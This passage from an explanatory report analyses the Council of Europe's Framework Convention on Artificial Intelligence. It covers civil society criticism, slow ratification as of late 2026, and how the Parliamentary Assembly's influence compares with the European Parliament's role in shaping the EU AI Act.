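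Like the ethics guidelines already in circulation, two sets of official principles could explain the match equally well. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles in May 2019, 17 months before the Assembly's package, and they covered many of the same topics. UNESCO adopted its own in November 2021.

The drafters also credited the OECD more specifically than they credited the Assembly. In the explanatory report, they said they took the definition of an AI system from the OECD and drew on its work for their examples of life-cycle activities. They acknowledged the Assembly's 2020 texts only in a general list, which does not mention Opinion 303. The Assembly may still have helped to make the principles familiar within the Council of Europe.

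### What the critics wanted

Civil society groups and independent bodies had made similar criticisms before the Assembly voted. In an open letter in March 2024, organisations and experts who had followed the negotiations asked governments to make the treaty cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. They warned that leaving out the private sector would give companies a "blank check". The signatories included the Conference of INGOs, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe.

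The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) welcomed the possibility of lodging complaints and the references to human dignity and public consultation. But it saw an "important protection gap" in the rules on companies and wanted stronger independent oversight. Equinet, the network of equality bodies, raised similar concerns. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's independent privacy watchdog, feared that the treaty's general and "largely declarative" provisions would lead states to apply it differently.

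| Demand | Who made it | Response in the Assembly's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage of companies | Open letter, ENNHRI, Amnesty International | Agreement in principle, but no amendment |
| No blanket security exemption | Open letter, ENNHRI, Conference of INGOs, Amnesty | Amendments 1 and 2 |
| Health and the environment | Conference of INGOs | Amendments 4 and 7 |
| A right to human review | Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights | Amendment 6, a reference to human review |
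| Clear prohibitions, or criteria for them | Amnesty, ENNHRI, Data Protection Supervisor, Commissioner | Amendment 8, without named uses or criteria |
| "Ensure" instead of "seek to ensure" | Conference of INGOs | No amendment |
| No blanket exemption for research and development | Amnesty | No amendment |

The Assembly was most cautious about prohibitions. Amnesty wanted the treaty to ban practices such as facial recognition in public and predictive policing. Ævarsdóttir understood the disappointment that the draft contained no "red lines", but left specific prohibitions to later instruments or the Conference of the Parties. She agreed that the phrase "seek to ensure" could weaken enforcement, but argued that the treaty's overall purpose should guide how states read it.

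The Conference of INGOs and Amnesty sent proposals to the Assembly, so they evidently thought its opinion was worth trying to influence. The Assembly formally proposed several of their demands, in language that governments could have inserted directly into the treaty. But these groups had already raised their main objections with the negotiators. Kleijssen thought the agreed draft fell short of the expectations that CAHAI had raised. He hoped, however, that the Conference of the Parties could develop the treaty, as similar committees had done for the conventions on data protection and cybercrime.

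### The case for a flexible treaty

Governments defended the general wording mainly by arguing that the treaty had to work in very different legal systems. The treaty therefore often lets states "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country can rely on existing laws if they are adequate. Ævarsdóttir accepted much of this argument. She saw the treaty's global reach as a large part of its value and understood that states from several continents would need flexibility.

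It is less clear that this required a weaker rule for everyone. Ævarsdóttir reported that some negotiating states, which she did not name, would not accept equal coverage of companies. Civil society groups argued in a letter to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken that if the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should seek an exception for itself rather than ask other countries to give up safeguards they were ready to adopt. The conditional opt-out that Ævarsdóttir could have accepted would similarly have let non-European states join without lowering the default for the rest.

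### Signatures without ratifications

Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories to the treaty on 23 October 2026: 15 Council of Europe member states, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

The treaty enters into force at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three. The treaty is not in force as of early December 2026, since it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027 even if four more signatories had ratified it in the last days of October.

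The Assembly's campaign for ratification has had little success so far. In Opinion 303 it asked its AI sub-committee to promote ratification, and it repeated the call in its texts of October 2025 and June 2026. No member state had ratified by late October 2026, even though the Assembly's members also sit in national parliaments. National procedures can take years, so this does not prove that the campaign has failed.

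The delay matters especially for the Assembly because it was relying on what would happen after adoption. The Conference of the Parties cannot start reviewing how states treat companies until the treaty is in force, and states do not have to report until they become parties. Even then, the Assembly has no guaranteed seat at the Conference, although it has asked to take part.

The declarations on private actors are a first test of the Assembly's appeal. Norway declared when it signed in September 2024 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to companies, as the Assembly had asked, though its declaration does not mention the Assembly. The EU made a similar commitment through its AI Act. Ukraine, also a member state, chose "other appropriate measures" in May 2025. As of late October 2026, the other 13 member states that had signed had made no declaration, but they can still make one when they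 ratify.

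## Comparison with the European Parliament and the EU AI Act

The European Parliament had the power that the Assembly lacked in 2024, because the EU's governments could not adopt the AI Act without the Parliament's agreement. Voters in the 27 EU states directly elect its 720 members for five-year terms, and the job is full-time.

*Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) describes how the EU makes most of its laws. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose these laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member governments, then amend the proposal on an equal footing until they agree on a single text. (The Council of the EU is not part of the Council of Europe.) Negotiators for both sides can seek a compromise at any stage in informal meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues.

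| | The Assembly | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 306, appointed from national parliaments | 720, directly elected |
| States covered | 46 | 27 |
| Proposing rules | Can ask the Committee of Ministers | Can ask the Commission |
| Amending rules | Can suggest changes to a draft treaty | Can amend most EU laws, if the Council of the EU agrees |
| Blocking rules | No | Yes, including the EU's entry into many treaties |
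| Penalties under the AI rules | None in the Framework Convention; states report to the Conference of the Parties and settle disputes peacefully | Fines under the AI Act of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

### Parallel requests in 2017 and 2020

Until the Commission proposes a law, the European Parliament can only ask for one, much like the Assembly. It asked for a law on robots on 16 February 2017, ten weeks before the Assembly's first recommendation on AI. According to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017), the Commission could refuse but had to give its reasons.

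The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) started from the problem of compensating people harmed by robots. Existing law could make a manufacturer, owner or user pay if that person could have foreseen and avoided the harm. It was less suited to a robot that learns from its own experience and behaves unpredictably, since the victim might be unable to show who was at fault. The Parliament also wanted humans to keep control over intelligent machines at all times, and advanced robots to have a "black box" that records the logic behind their decisions. Nine years before the Assembly proposed a moratorium on "super AI", the resolution noted that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

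According to *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in the European Parliament's legislative database, the Parliament asked the Commission to explore solutions for a future directive, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. In the long run, the most sophisticated robots could be given the legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Assembly took the opposite view that April, insisting that responsibility always lies with a human being. The summary records the Parliament's vote as 451 in favour and 138 against, while EU Reporter gave 396 and 123. Either count was enough for a formal request to the Commission, which requires a majority of all members of the Parliament.

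The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. A parliament's request was not binding on the executive in Brussels any more than in Strasbourg.

On 20 October 2020, the European Parliament adopted three resolutions on AI, two days before the Assembly's Standing Committee adopted its package. In one, Parliament requested a regulation on the ethics of AI and attached a complete draft. In another, it requested a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI systems liable for harm even without fault, and again attached a draft. The third, on intellectual property, contained no formal request for legislation. The Assembly asked the Council of Europe's then 47 governments to support a treaty and described the features it should have, but did not draft any articles.

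The Commission proposed the AI Act six months later, on 21 April 2021. In its explanatory memorandum, it cited the October resolutions and said it was responding to explicit requests from the European Parliament and the heads of government. The Committee of Ministers did not credit the Assembly in this way. But Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation in July 2019, before becoming Commission President, so the European Parliament was also asking for something already on its way. Its request for liability rules was less successful. The Commission proposed a narrower directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

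### How one amendment became law

The European Parliament gained its advantage once it had a proposal to amend. One of its main demands was a fundamental rights impact assessment, in which an organisation works out how an AI system could harm people's rights before using it. Neither the Commission's proposal for the AI Act nor the governments' negotiating position of December 2022 included one.

| Stage | Who must make the assessment | What the duty involves |
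|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Nobody | |
| European Parliament's position, June 2023 | Nearly all organisations that use a high-risk system | A plan to reduce the harms, without which the organisation may not use the system; larger organisations also have to consult the people affected |
| Final Act, Article 27, June 2024 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | A description of the risks and of the response if they materialise; notification of the authorities |

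The European Parliament's version would have required a private company that ranks job applicants with AI to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. The final Act does not require this, although the software's developer must still manage risks to those rights. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI must make the assessment. The negotiators also dropped the rule against using a system without a plan to reduce its harms, and moved consultation of the people affected from the articles to the preamble.

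The European Parliament won a much narrower assessment duty than it wanted. But the assessment was absent from the other two institutions' texts and entered the law after the Parliament demanded it. This is far better evidence of influence than any the Assembly has for its eleven amendments to the Framework Convention.

The European Parliament gained less on live facial recognition. The Commission had proposed to ban police from using it in public places, except for certain searches, threats and serious crimes. In 2023 the Parliament voted to remove the exceptions, but the governments insisted on them. The final Act lets police use the technology to look for missing people, prevent an imminent attack or find suspects of listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority normally has to approve each use first. The police must also have completed a fundamental rights impact assessment,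 a requirement that came from the Parliament's other amendment.

Both parliaments were defeated on national security. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act excluded only military systems, but EU governments added an exclusion for national security, and the European Parliament conceded it in the negotiations. The Act excludes only systems used "exclusively" for such purposes, so a system that a security service shares with an ordinary police force can still fall under the Act. The Framework Convention's exemption is broader because it covers any activity "related to" protecting national security interests.

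### No visible trace of the Assembly in the AI Act

There is no good evidence that the Assembly's texts influenced the AI Act. The Assembly and the European Parliament both wanted human control, transparency and independent oversight, but the European Parliament had put its own draft law to the Commission before the Assembly adopted its 2020 package. Assembly members from EU states could have pressed their governments, which negotiated the Act, but there is no documented case of this.

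Later EU papers do not suggest a connection either. The European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026), the committee report on joining the Framework Convention, lists international texts that the treaty's drafters took into account. The list has the OECD, UNESCO and G7 principles and a 2020 recommendation of the Committee of Ministers, but nothing by the Assembly. The report also says that the fundamental rights impact assessment "directly reflects" the treaty's emphasis on managing risks in advance. This can only be a resemblance, because the European Parliament voted for the assessment eleven months before the governments adopted the treaty.

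### How the EU joined the treaty

The European Commission negotiated the Framework Convention for the EU while the AI Act was still going through the European Parliament and the Council of the EU. In June 2025 it proposed that the EU join the treaty. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025) concludes that the EU should join by itself, without its member states, because only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules, and the treaty largely overlaps with the AI Act. Both use the same OECD-based definition of AI and contain similar duties on transparency, risk and complaints.

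The EU could not join the treaty without the European Parliament's consent, whereas the Assembly could only give an opinion. Neither body could amend the text. The Parliament consented on 11 March 2026. Its committees had approved the recommendation by 77 votes to 19, and the plenary vote was 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of the EU approved accession on 21 April, and the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

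The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) sets the terms for the EU to join the Council of Europe's AI convention. If only the EU joins, the 27 national parliaments in the EU would have no ratification bill to pass, and Assembly members from those countries would have no reason to press ministers for one. The Assembly would thus lose one of its means of influence in more than half of its member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* accordingly shows no separate signature by an EU member state. The Assembly's ratification campaign can therefore add only the other 19 Council of Europe members, 15 of which had signed by late October 2026. Unless the EU changes its approach, the three member-state ratifications that the treaty needs to enter into force must also come from this group.

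The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention, one for each of its member states. If all the other signatories joined with one vote each, the EU would have 27 of the 47 votes. The Conference has to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so a single party could object. If one did, the Council of the European Union wants the Commission to propose that member states join alongside the EU. National parliaments in the EU could then have a ratification to debate.

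The decision also limits what the Assembly can expect from the Conference. The Commission and the governments will set the EU's position there, and the Commission is to refrain from discussing national security. The EU, the largest party to the treaty, will therefore not help to reopen the national security exemption, the one the Assembly most wanted to narrow.

As the Assembly had recommended to states, the EU declared that it would apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. It said it would do this "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and that other EU laws may contribute. Norway made the same promise without tying it to a particular law.

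That qualification matters because the AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems, while the treaty's principles apply to any system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Data protection and anti-discrimination law fill part of the gap. Where a gap remains, the EU will have to explain in its reports to the Conference how companies outside the Act's stricter rules are meeting the treaty's standards. The declaration is a real commitment, but it did not require the EU to write new rules for companies, and the decision does not attribute the declaration to the Assembly.

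### Wider reach against stronger enforcement

The AI Act is a much better guide than the Council of Europe's treaty to what a company must do. It forbids specific practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work or in schools, and prescribes documentation, data quality and human oversight for high-risk systems. The treaty text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), mostly obliges each party to "adopt or maintain measures" towards a general aim. Each party must set up independent oversight and report within two years of joining, but the treaty prescribes no fines. The European Parliament's rapporteurs called the treaty an "international baseline" and noted that it does not explicitly require human oversight.

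The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models also have few equivalents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules in jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. It found that none of those outside the EU legally obliges developers to have their models evaluated, and that only 22 per cent of all the provisions it mapped were in binding law. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

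An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) lists the new dates. The postponed duties include the fundamental rights impact assessment. The EU had promised to carry out the treaty through the AI Act, yet it delayed an important part of the Act about ten weeks after ratifying the treaty. The European Parliament also had to agree to the delay, so its power to amend laws can weaken them as well as strengthen them.

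Anton Leicht, whose critique Schwab and colleagues summarise, sees the repeated delays as a sign that the AI Act has faltered, and considers enforcement against the leading developers politically fragile. Leicht is no more hopeful about treaties, because the United States government regards control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. The criticism of the AI Act may prove premature, since the Commission could not use its powers over these developers until August 2026. The objection to treaties is a serious one for the Framework Convention, which the United States has signed but not ratified.

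The treaty's main advantage is that it can bind governments the EU cannot legislate for. The AI Act reaches a British or Swiss company that sells an AI system in the EU, but it does not govern how a British police force or a Swiss welfare office treats people at home. Ratification would put both under international duties. The treaty also addresses threats to democracy more broadly than the Act. The Act treats certain systems as high-risk, including some meant to influence elections or to help judges. Article 5 of the treaty requires measures that seek to prevent the use of any kind of AI system to undermine democratic institutions, judicial independence or the separation of powers.

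The Framework Convention's reach is still less global than its openness to all continents suggests. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate it, of which five were Latin American and none was African or from South or Southeast Asia. Of those five, only Uruguay has signed.

The AI Act's rules might also spread without a treaty, if companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Arda explains this "Brussels effect" with the example of EU data protection law. The effect may be weaker for AI. Schwab and colleagues report the argument that a company can sell the same trained model worldwide and supply the full EU paperwork only to European customers. They also cite the opposing view that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so signatories would find it costly to maintain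 a different version for each market. Even if that is right, the effect would spread rules for developers without giving people outside the EU any new protection against a government that uses AI badly. The treaty could fill that gap once enough states ratify it.
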